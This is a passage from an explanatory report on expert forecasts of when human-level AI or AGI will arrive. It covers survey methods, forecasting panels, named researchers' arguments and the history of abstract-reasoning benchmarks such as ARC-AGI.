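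The two forms of the question produce very different dates. In 2023, people who named years put the 50% date at 2040, while people who gave probabilities put it at 2057. Grace and colleagues saw the same pattern in every question about timing in 2016, and they note that forecasting researchers had already found it elsewhere. They knew of no good reason to trust one form over the other, so they averaged the results. The published date of 2047 therefore lies between the two, and few people may have held that date themselves.

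AI Impacts got a different answer in 2023 with a third method. It asked people how long they had worked in their subfield, and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the subfield had covered in that time. A subfield that covered 20 percent of the distance in five years would need 20 more years at the same pace. By this calculation, the median respondent's subfield would reach human level in 19 years. Most respondents also said that progress had sped up during their careers, which would shorten the wait. But human-level performance in most existing subfields would not amount to HLMI, because there are tasks that no subfield works on.

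So the same researchers, in the same month, can be said to expect human-level AI in 17, 19, 34 or 93 years, where 93 is the FAOL estimate. Grace and colleagues take these wording effects as evidence that even the pooled answer to any one question is not an accurate guide. The trend over time is more reliable because AI Impacts kept the wording the same. In 2023, even the question form that produced later estimates gave a shorter wait than the 37 years from both forms combined in 2022.

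Wording affects some answers less than this. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, Grace points out that four versions of a question about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or something comparable, all had median answers of 5 or 10 percent in 2023. A question about dates leaves more room for error because a respondent can give a date 200 years away.

### From three answers to a curve

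With either form of the question, each respondent gives only three points of a forecast, for example a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 19 percent within 20 and 41 percent within 50. AI Impacts then fits a gamma curve to these points, a standard statistical curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100 percent. Two numbers determine how soon and how steeply the curve rises, and AI Impacts chooses them so that it passes as close as possible to the three points.

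The respondent in this invented example never gave a 50% date; the estimate of about 66 years from now comes from the fitted curve. But someone who suspects that machines will never do the job could give the same answers. A curve that levels off at 48 percent, and so never reaches 50 percent, passes within three percentage points of all three answers. A gamma curve cannot level off below 100 percent, so the method represents this person's doubt as a late date.

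The curve's shape matters most for full automation of labor (FAOL). In 2023, half the sample gave probabilities for FAOL by set dates, the latest of which was 2073, 50 years away. The pooled 50% date was 2116, 43 years later. The shape matters much less for tasks that people expect within a decade.

AI Impacts then pools the curves by averaging all respondents' probabilities for each year. The 50% date is the year in which that average reaches 50 percent. This method gives weight to people who expect a very long wait. If one respondent in ten answers "never", that person adds nothing to the average in any year, so the other nine must average about 56 percent before the pooled curve reaches 50 percent.

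Another way to pool the answers is to take the median of each person's own 50% date. For the 2016 answers, this gives 2057 instead of 2061, a small difference that comes entirely from the pooling method. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, stresses that both fitting and pooling depend on judgement calls. A headline date from these surveys should therefore come with the method that produced it.

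### How far researchers disagree

Averaging forecasts can also make a divided field appear to hold a moderate view. If one forecaster is certain that HLMI will arrive in 2030 and another is certain that it will arrive in 2100, their average probability that it has arrived is 50 percent from 2030 until 2100. Any date in between could then be reported as the median forecast, even though neither forecaster expects HLMI to arrive on that date.

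The real answers are spread out in much the same way. The 2023 forecast has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, but Grace and colleagues explain that this reflects the larger sample. The narrower interval means they know the average more precisely, not that researchers had come to agree.

Estimates differ partly by where respondents studied. In 2016, the pooled 50% date for HLMI was 30 years away among respondents with a first degree from Asia and 74 years away among those with one from North America. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia still expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. Nobody has a tested explanation for this. Seniority and citation count made no significant difference in either survey.

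Researchers also disagree about specific feats of reasoning. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute estimated in 2025 the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81 percent or more, and another quarter at 30 percent or less. The question has a clear outcome and a fixed deadline, so most of the disagreement must be about what machines will be able to do.

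Some kinds of researcher are also underrepresented in the samples. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues looked up a random selection of respondents and nonrespondents. The share working in industry was 61 percent as large among respondents as among nonrespondents. Invitees with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee. Women and people in Asia were also less likely to respond, though the difference for Asia was small.

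The gap is probably wider in the latest round. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to survey. These researchers have seen the newest systems before release, so including too few of them might make the pooled date too late. But their careers and shares depend on rapid progress, so including more of them would not necessarily make the date more accurate.

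The surveys avoid one obvious bias, that the people who reply might be those with strong views on the subject. Only 7.6 percent of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI might arrive. But this also means that most answers came from people who had not thought about it much and had about 15 minutes for the whole questionnaire. They are experts on how AI works, but very few have practice in forecasting.

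### When every ability has to be present

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do *every* task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) covers every occupation. Hendrycks and colleagues' test requires full marks for ten abilities. Forecasting milestones like these means estimating when machines will gain the last required ability, which depends on whether they gain the abilities separately or together.

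Suppose that AGI requires ten abilities and that each is 90 percent likely to exist by 2040. If the abilities are independent, the chance that all ten exist by then is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If they all depend on the same advance and arrive together, the chance is 90 percent. Two forecasters who agree about each ability could therefore still disagree about whether AGI is likely by 2040.

Whether the ten abilities arrive together or independently can change the 50% date for AGI by 12 years. This example assumes that from 2026 onwards each ability has the same chance of arriving in any given year, set so that it has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040. Each ability then has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If all ten arrive together, the 50% date for AGI is also 2030. If they are independent, it is 2042.

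Most people would expect something in between. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that some general method will deliver all ten abilities by 2040. If it fails, engineers must develop each ability separately, with a 50 percent chance of success on each. Any one ability is still 90 percent likely (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), but the chance of having all ten is now about 80 percent. Almost all of that comes from the general method, because the chance of ten separate successes at even odds is only about one in a thousand.

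Forecasters' theories of intelligence affect the dates they predict. Someone who believes that chatbots have acquired a general ability to learn will expect the remaining skills to arrive close together. Someone who sees a collection of separately trained skills will multiply the probabilities of achieving each one and reach a later date. The evidence so far supports neither extreme. GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in seven of Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities, which suggests a common cause, but long-term memory storage stayed at zero.

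The same reasoning might explain some of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. The HLMI question may lead people to picture a single machine, while the FAOL questions go through a list of occupations one at a time. If the list makes people treat the occupations as separate problems, they will give a later date for the last one. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to give some respondents the list before the HLMI question and see whether their date changes.

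HLMI also requires physical skills, such as folding laundry. A late date for HLMI or FAOL is therefore weak evidence that a person expects abstract reasoning to come late.

### Panels that ask about AGI

Newer forecasts of AGI come from groups other than conference authors. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people whose predictions in past tournaments were unusually accurate. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the institute's spring 2026 results. On Metaculus, anyone can make or revise predictions at any time. The Metaculus dates below come from its list of AGI questions in July 2026.

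| Who answered, and when | What has to exist | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
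| Forecasting Research Institute superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | First "general AI system" | October 2032 |

The institute's forecast of 2050 assumes that most of the panel's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The panel's median estimate of the chance of this was 80 percent. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about half of that, or 40 percent, and it would reach 50 percent only at a later date. This is approximate, because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person. The AI Impacts date of 2042 is not directly comparable, because it includes the possibility of failure, which the 2050 forecast leaves out.

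The institute's experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, probably because of differences in who answered and how they were asked. The institute's definition cannot explain the later date. It requires machines to outperform nine out of ten professionals, but it leaves out most physical work and does not require machines to be cheaper than people. HLMI has that cost requirement and covers all work, including surgery and plumbing. The institute's panel also answered more than a year later, after a period of rapid progress that would be expected to make estimates earlier.

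The same panel expects AI to reach a narrower target much sooner. It forecast when an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, as measured by the research organisation METR. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long the tasks that AI could complete at this success rate would be by the end of 2026. All three groups gave medians between 3 and 4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. METR added a stronger model to its chart on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts therefore expect about 20 years to pass between AI completing a full day's software work and AI outperforming 90 percent of professionals in every field.

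Each of the two Metaculus questions lists tests that a single system must pass, so joint requirements affect their dates too. The "weakly general" system must pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges chat with it and try to tell it from a person, do well on a school mathematics exam and on sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and learn a difficult old video game. The "general AI system" must assemble a model car, pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, answer expert-level questions in many subjects and write programs. These tests are concrete, so they are easier to judge than "every task", but passing them would fall far short of HLMI, which largely explains why these dates are the earliest in the table.

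Metaculus forecasts, which users are free to update, also show how quickly opinion can change. Grace and colleagues report that the median forecast for the first general AI system was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in early 2025. By July 2026 it had moved slightly later, to October 2032. Models improved greatly over this period. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so the changes may partly reflect who was forecasting at the time.

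Some surveys include questions about how AGI might be achieved. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches, meaning more computing power and data for the same kinds of model, would produce AGI. The question did not mention a date, although sceptics often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off. A respondent could think that scaling will fail and that researchers will find something better within a few years.

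Some AI researchers seem to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon even though they think it requires a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article in Romanian, describes an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. About 22 percent said that AGI already existed, and a further 44 percent expected it within five years, yet 52 percent said that reaching it required a fundamental breakthrough. If nobody who said AGI already existed was among that 52 percent, at least 18 percent of the respondents must have expected both the breakthrough and AGI within five years. The poll is too small to represent the field.

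## The reasons individual experts give for short and long estimates

The AI Impacts surveys record the dates that researchers choose, but not their reasons. Some well-known experts have explained theirs in public, and they disagree mainly about what today's large language models lack. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. Some experts think they cannot form abstractions. Others think they have no grasp of the physical world, or that they cannot keep learning or have original ideas. Several researchers give early dates whatever the models lack, because they think AI systems will soon do the research that finds it.

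Nearly all of these experts have a company, a benchmark or a reputation that depends on the answer. Experts on both sides have such interests, so they are no reason to discount only one side.

### Abstraction

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, a 2022 essay for Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came close to saying that perception was nearly solved and reasoning was not. He granted that synthetic images were becoming more realistic and that speech recognition often worked in noisy places, but he thought AI that could understand an article or deal with unexpected obstacles was "likely decades away".

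In one of Marcus's examples, a Tesla on autopilot drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign in the road, and slowed only when the driver intervened. According to Marcus, the car could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but could not handle the two together.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Language models learn surface patterns, so they do well on cases like those in their training and often fail on others.
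2. More data and computing power cover more cases but do not change how the models learn.
3. General intelligence means coping with cases that nobody prepared for.

AGI therefore needs a different method. Marcus favours hybrid systems whose parts work in different ways, as R&D World (2026) reports, and he says he first described how systems fail outside their training data in 1998. He defines AGI strictly. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026) require robust, flexible competence across many environments and tasks, and they deny that high benchmark scores demonstrate such competence.

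Marcus's diagnosis has stayed the same, but his estimates have moved earlier. In 2022 he wrote of "decades", which meant the 2040s at the earliest. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, written around the end of May 2026, Marcus (2026) said that "We won't see AGI this decade", which rules out only the years to 2030. He added that he was "100% with" an estimate by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which Marcus converts to 2031–2036. He may have been endorsing Hassabis's reasons more than the range, but he now treats as reasonable a date that his 2022 essay implied was unlikely.

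Melanie Mitchell concluded in 2021 that no AI system came anywhere close to humanlike abstraction, which supports the first step of the argument. But she was describing the gap between machines and people at the time, not estimating how long it would take to close, so someone could agree with her and still expect fast progress.

François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, argued in 2024 that language models were a dead end on the way to AGI, and that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years by drawing money and attention to them. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted the remark in October 2026 as Chollet's steadfast belief. But that spring, when his foundation released a set of game-like puzzles called ARC-AGI-3, Chollet had said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress towards AGI, according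 to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. He said that even the top models scored below 1 percent at the time. By September the foundation had measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a language model, at 62.7 percent on its standard setup, which was real progress by the criterion Chollet had announced in advance.

Also in September, he returned to a 2021 thread in which he had predicted that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* quotes him calling this idea "obvious by the day". The prediction is about how scientists will work, so it is a mistake to read it as a date for AGI.

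The weakest step in Marcus's argument is the second. In 2022 he complained that GPT-3, a language model, struggled with basic arithmetic. Hindustan Times' *Artificial general intelligence may be just 5 to 7 years away* reports that in February 2026 Hassabis told an audience in India that AI systems win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but sometimes get elementary maths wrong if someone words the question a certain way. Marcus can reply that the underlying fault is still there. But if each list of failures shrinks within a few years, more training may eventually enable models to do nearly everything people want done, whether or not they form abstractions as people do. His argument also includes no reason why a new method should take decades to find.

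Marcus, Mitchell and Chollet would all gain standing if abstraction proved to be the obstacle. Marcus, an emeritus professor who sold an AI company to Uber, is now best known as a critic of language models. Mitchell has spent much of her career on analogy. Chollet co-founded the organisation behind ARC-AGI, and his company Ndea is working on an alternative to today's methods.

### The physical world

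Yann LeCun developed the convolutional neural network, a design for recognising images, in the late 1980s, and later spent 12 years running AI research at Meta. According to the summary of his podcast interview *EP20* (2025), he thinks the hardest step in AI is reaching the intelligence of a dog, a view close to Moravec's paradox.

LeCun argues that acting sensibly requires predicting the results of one's actions. People and animals can do this because they have a model of how the world works, which they build mostly by watching and handling things. Text contains little of this knowledge, so he concludes that training on text alone cannot produce human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that he told an audience at Davos in January 2026, "We need the real world."

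LeCun supports the claim about text with a calculation reported in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text, which at three bytes each come to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that vision sends the brain about two megabytes a second. The article puts the child's total at nearly 100 terabytes, though these figures multiply to about 115. By either figure, the child has taken in more data through the eyes than the model has through text.

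LeCun's alternative, called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, converts its input into a more abstract description and predicts how that description will change. Some video models instead try to predict every pixel of the next frame, including unpredictable details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A system like LeCun's could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one, and he regards such internal simulation as real reasoning. Gamble reports in *AI for the Real World* that LeCun thinks the written-out steps language models produce before answering are a very inefficient substitute. LeCun avoids the term AGI and describes intelligence as the ability to solve new problems without having trained for them, which is nearly the same as Chollet's view.

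Yann LeCun's public statements in 2026 reject other people's dates without offering a year of his own. In May he said that human-level AI was not coming any time soon, according to Capacity. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he told students in Paris in September that language models were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence. Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of the ImageNet photograph collection, makes the related argument that machines need what she calls spatial intelligence, an understanding of how things are arranged and move in three dimensions.

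The data comparison is limited evidence. One second of looking at a wall is almost identical to the next, so two megabytes of vision may teach a child less than two megabytes of text. Children who are blind from birth also learn to reason abstractly, which suggests that abstract reasoning does not depend on that stream of images. Developers now train their main models on pictures and video too, so an argument about text alone no longer applies to them. LeCun admits in *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that he was surprised by how well simple prediction worked for text, after at least ten years of trying it on video. That result supports his view that the physical world is harder to learn, but it also suggests that machines could reach high levels of abstract reasoning before they master the physical world. If so, a late date from LeCun reflects when he expects machines to match dogs' abilities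 as much as when he expects them to match mathematicians'.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to build these models of the world (Brown University, 2026), and Li co-founded World Labs for a similar purpose. Both companies have more to offer investors if language models fall short.

### Learning, memory and originality

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Hassabis both think highly of current models but name specific abilities the models still need. Karpathy's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled *AGI is still a decade away*. R&D World reports that he has also said the best models solve complex maths problems while struggling with "some very dumb problems". Karpathy made his name building this kind of system, so his caution does not come from hostility to it.

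Hassabis gives a fuller list of problems. Developers train a model and then freeze it, so it does not keep learning on the job as an employee would. It can plan a short task but not a project lasting years. It is also inconsistent, and can answer a question brilliantly but fail when the wording changes slightly. An AGI must have all the cognitive abilities of people, so developers must solve each of these problems first. In December 2025 he estimated that half of the remaining progress would come from scale and half from innovation, according to 鉅亨網's *Google DeepMind執行長*. He expects AGI within years because he thinks the innovations will keep coming. The article reports that he cited the transformer, the network design behind language models, and the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as key breakthroughs of the past decade.

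People who expect earlier dates can answer that developers can get most of the benefits of human learning without copying it. A frozen model can keep notes and read them before its next task, and every few months its developer can replace it with a model trained on newer material. Whether that is enough depends on the job. A model can easily look up a note about a client, but an apprentice surgeon acquires some skills that can't be written down.

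Hassabis also asks for originality and sets a very high standard for it. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes the Einstein Test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Nearly all people would fail this test, so the estimated date for a machine to pass it is much later than the date for ordinary abstract reasoning. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the surviving writing from before 1911 is a small fraction of what models train on today.

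Hassabis separates solving a conjecture from thinking of an important new one. In late November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. If other mathematicians confirm the proof, it will be an extraordinary feat of reasoning, but it will not meet Hassabis's standard, because a person supplied the conjecture.

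### How Hassabis's date moved

Hassabis has given enough dates that we can ask why they changed. The earliest date below comes from StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind*, the April one from The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, and the latest from Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026).

| When he spoke | What he said | Years this implies |
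|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 (Davos) | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| February 2026 (India) | Five to eight years | 2031–2034 |
| April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 |
| Late May 2026 (Stanford) | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

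The middle of his range moved about three and a half years closer between January and May. After Google's developer conference in May, he pointed to new evidence from agents, AI systems that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision. "We can see agents really happening now", he said, according to NDTV. But the problems he listed in April were much the same as in February, and he said then that scaling was yielding somewhat less than it once had. He had not announced a solution to any of the problems on his list.

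He does not seem to have lowered the cognitive standard in his definition of AGI. In March 2025 he required all the complicated abilities that people have, and in October 2026 the full range of human cognition. It is less clear whether he still requires physical intelligence. At Davos he said that AGI would also need it and that robotics was still "way off", but accounts of the October interview describe only cognitive abilities. If he has dropped the physical requirement, he could give an earlier date without expecting machines to reason any sooner.

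The audience may also explain part of the change. At Davos, Hassabis was answering an interviewer who had asked whether AGI had already arrived, as Sam Altman of OpenAI had suggested, and he explained why it had not. In May he had just presented Google's products to developers, and Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. News reports also make his estimate less clear. Hindustan Times reports that he expects AGI in five to eight years, but also that he said AI at the level of an autonomous PhD student is probably more than a decade away. These estimates conflict under his definition of AGI.

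The January and May ranges share the year 2031, so someone who thought AGI most likely around then could have given both answers, stressing the distance in one and the closeness in the other. In April Hassabis said that his view had not changed since 2010, when his co-founder Shane Legg predicted AGI in 20 years, which gives the May date of 2030. The October range was a real change of forecast, since it does not overlap with January's and Hassabis said he was "updating nearer and nearer". An early date helps the laboratory he leads compete for customers and researchers, but that was also true when he gave the later dates.

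### Automated AI research

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by about the start of 2028. StartupCafe reports the same forecast as "most tasks", a much lower standard. In May 2026 NDTV summarised his estimate as not much later than 2027. That September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, "is starting to happen across the industry".

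Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped invent one of the main techniques for training chatbots, gives the most detailed recent argument for an early date. In November 2026 he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, as Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him. By this he means systems much better than people at almost everything. His argument, as told in Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, and in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), has three main steps:

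1. AI has begun to automate mathematical research. Christiano argues that the advances of October 2026 alone surpassed those of the previous decade.
2. Research on machine learning is a lot like mathematics. It is messier and needs more computing power, but companies are investing far more in automating it.
3. Once AI systems do this research, progress could speed up enough to fit ten years of it into one.

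This argument does not require knowing what today's models lack. If the models need continual learning or a better model of the physical world, automated researchers will look for it. Christiano also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to. The forecasting group AI Futures moved to much earlier dates because of the same estimate. Christiano says his clearest past mistake was expecting slower progress.

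He gives superintelligence a one-in-three chance of existing by November 2027, so his 50% date is later than that. He also makes a slower case that does not depend on a sudden acceleration. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years, and if it continues as it has since 2018, AI systems could outperform the best people at everything by about 2030.

Other researchers accept the third step but expect AI research to be automated later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI research to be fully automated around 2030 or 2031, and AI to beat people at every job around 2033. But he said that if he saw the first milestone reached, he would expect the second within about a year. He knew that his two dates are further apart than that. The claims are compatible because a 50% date depends on the whole range of possible futures,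 including those in which automation comes late.

The comparison with mathematics is the easiest part of Christiano's argument to challenge. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so an AI system can try many ideas and learn which ones work. Hassabis has said that this lets models generate almost unlimited training data in mathematics and programming. But to find out whether a new training method improves judgement, researchers may have to train a large model and then argue about how to test it. Zvi reports that many people see "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas, as the main thing that still requires humans. If AI systems acquire it more slowly than mathematical skill, the rapid acceleration Christiano describes may still come, but later.

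Zvi notes in *AI #195* that Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Amodei therefore has a direct interest in investors believing that powerful AI is near. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks for himself, and leads a nonprofit whose safety research matters more if the danger is close. Both men also want AI companies to slow down, which would reduce those companies' sales. LeCun suspects that Amodei's warnings are partly a way to look ethical.

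### Extending a trend or waiting for an invention

Marcus accepts Hassabis's definition of AGI and says AGI is not close for exactly the reasons Hassabis gave in January, but they differ on what usually happens to problems of this kind. Hassabis has watched models improve for years and expects researchers to solve the remaining problems on roughly the same schedule. Marcus says he has heard for a quarter of a century that a little more data would solve them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* finds similar doubts among researchers who have left the large AI companies to try other methods. They think human minds have a basic ingredient that language models cannot reproduce, although the article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

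This difference alone can separate two estimates by almost two decades. Suppose two forecasters in 2026 agree about every result published so far, and both expect machines to match people on every existing test by 2030. One counts that as AGI, so her date is 2030. The other thinks AGI also needs an invention that the tests do not measure. He gives that invention a 3 percent chance of arriving each year, so he gives AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by about 2049.

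Most experts give some weight to both possibilities. If the second forecaster thought there was a 60% chance that the trend would be enough by itself, his 50% date would also be 2030. At 40% it would be about 2032, and at 20% about 2041. A moderate change in this one probability can therefore move his date by about a decade.

Automated research would raise the yearly chance of the invention. If ten years of progress took place in one, as Christiano thinks possible, a 3 percent chance per year would become about 26 percent, and the wait for a 50 percent chance would fall from 23 years to a little over two. If research only doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the wait would still be about 11 years. Research could also at most double in speed if half of all research time went on experiments that AI cannot speed up, even if AI did the other half instantly.

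Nobody knows the yearly chance of an invention of the required kind, and estimates from history depend on which past inventions are counted. Someone who counts the success of deep learning in 2012 and the transformer in 2017 has seen two in 14 years. At that rate, there is a 50% chance of another within about four and a half years. But Narayanan points out that the main ideas behind the 2012 success had been around since the 1980s. Someone who therefore counts only the transformer has seen one invention in about 40 years, which implies a 50% chance of another within about 27 years.

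## Controlled tests of abstract reasoning in machines

Marcus and Hassabis support their estimates largely with single failures, but a machine can fail a single case for many reasons. In a controlled test, researchers keep the rule the same and change one thing at a time, such as the shapes or the colours, to find out whether a system has learned the rule or only the examples. Neural networks did very badly on such tests in 2018. Since spring 2025, the best score on one widely used test has risen from 3% to almost 96%. On a harder test, released in March 2026, the best score rose from under 1% to 81% within eight months.

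### Judging whether two shapes are the same

By 2018, convolutional networks could label photographs better than people. *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) tested them on a task that looks far easier. Each image contained two simple curves, and the network had to classify them as the same or different.

The researchers started with an existing set of 23 problems, each with an unstated rule that divides drawings of simple outlines into two classes. Some rules concern arrangement, such as whether one shape lies inside another, and others concern whether shapes are the same. The networks learned most of the arrangement rules well but had trouble with the sameness rules. People usually learn such rules from a few dozen examples at most, and several animal species can also tell same from different.

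The 23 problems differ in many ways besides their rules, so the second experiment used one kind of image for two questions. Each image contained small random patterns of black and white squares. One group of networks had to say whether the patterns were identical, and another whether they lay side by side or one above the other. The networks judging arrangement learned easily at every image size. Those judging sameness learned with small images, but as the images grew they needed more training and eventually failed, although the patterns stayed the same size. In a larger image the same patterns can appear in many more positions, which makes the task much harder for a method that memorises whole images but not for one that compares the two patterns. Kim and colleagues concluded that the networks were memorising.

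The problem persisted in larger networks. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Puebla and Bowers trained networks on one family of shapes and tested them on a very different one. Scores fell sharply, even though the relation was the same.

Changes in training have since removed much of the difficulty. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) started with networks already trained on large collections of ordinary pictures. After further training on the same-different task, they could judge objects they had never seen, provided these resembled those used in this further training. The 2025 paper used meta-learning, which trains a network on many small tasks so that it gets good at learning new ones, and got convolutional networks to learn the relation in a form that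 carried over to new shapes. The 2018 failure depended heavily on how the network was trained, though many people had taken it as a limit of the network's design.

### Matrix puzzles with parts held back

In the same year, DeepMind ran a more elaborate experiment using puzzles like Raven's Progressive Matrices (Barrett, Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2018, *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*). Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last panel missing, and the solver picks that panel from eight candidates, so guessing scores 12.5% on average.

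A program generated the puzzles from rules with three parts: a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. For example, the combination "progression, shape, colour" gives rows in which the shapes get steadily darker. Because the program set every part of each rule, the researchers could leave some parts out of the 1.2 million training puzzles and save them for the test.

Their best network, which compares the panels two at a time, scored 62.6% on new puzzles of the kind it had trained on. A standard image-recognition network scored 42%. The researchers then retrained the best network seven times, each time holding back a different feature from the training puzzles. The middle column gives its score on new puzzles of the kind it had trained on, and the last column gives its score on puzzles with the held-back feature.

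| What was new in the test | Familiar kind | New kind |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the individual puzzles | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Sizes and shades that fall between familiar ones | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Familiar rules in unfamiliar pairs | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Familiar attributes in unfamiliar pairs | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Unfamiliar combinations of relation, object and attribute | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| Any rule about types of line | 59.5% | 14.4% |
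| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |
| Sizes and shades outside the familiar range | 69.3% | 17.2% |

In the last condition, the network was trained on one half of the range of sizes and shades and tested on the other half. A person who notices that shapes get darker along a row can apply the rule to any set of greys. The network's score fell from 69.3% to little better than guessing. It did much better on values between those in its training data, where it could rely on their similarity to familiar cases.

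Barrett and colleagues also trained the network to name the rule as well as choose the panel. This raised its score on familiar puzzles from 62.6% to 76.9%. However, its score fell slightly, from 17.2% to 15.5%, on puzzles that required applying the rule outside the familiar range.

The puzzles are also hard for people. In informal trials, people with plenty of practice scored above 80%, while newcomers often solved only the simplest ones. The researchers did not give people the same restricted training, so the results do not show how much it would have lowered their scores. In Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 test, GPT-5 was still only partly proficient at such puzzles.

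### A new rule in every puzzle

Both 2018 studies gave a network an enormous number of examples of one kind of problem. In Chollet's benchmark, now known as ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, each a pair of coloured grids showing an input and its output. The solver has to produce the output for a new input.

The following puzzle is invented, but typical. All the grids have eight rows and eight columns, with a black background.

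1. The first input has a grey shape of five squares on the left, a grey shape of two squares on the right, and a single red square in the top corner. In the output, the five-square shape is red.
2. The second input has a shape of four squares on the left, one of three on the right, and a blue corner. In the output, the four-square shape is blue.
3. The third input has a lone grey square on the left, a shape of six squares on the right, and a green corner. In the output, the six-square shape is green.

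The test input has three grey shapes, of two, three and seven squares, and a yellow corner. The rule is to paint the largest shape the colour of the corner, so the answer is to colour the seven-square shape yellow. After two examples, "paint the shape on the left" would fit just as well, but the third rules it out. The test has a new colour and a new number of shapes, so copying the nearest example fails. The solver has to get every square right, and a grid with 63 of 64 squares correct gets no credit.

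ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one puzzle. In this style, the invented puzzle might require the solver to paint the largest shape if the coloured square is at the top and the smallest if it is at the bottom, then delete every shape that touches an edge. The designers also left out puzzles that computers had solved by trying huge numbers of simple rules.

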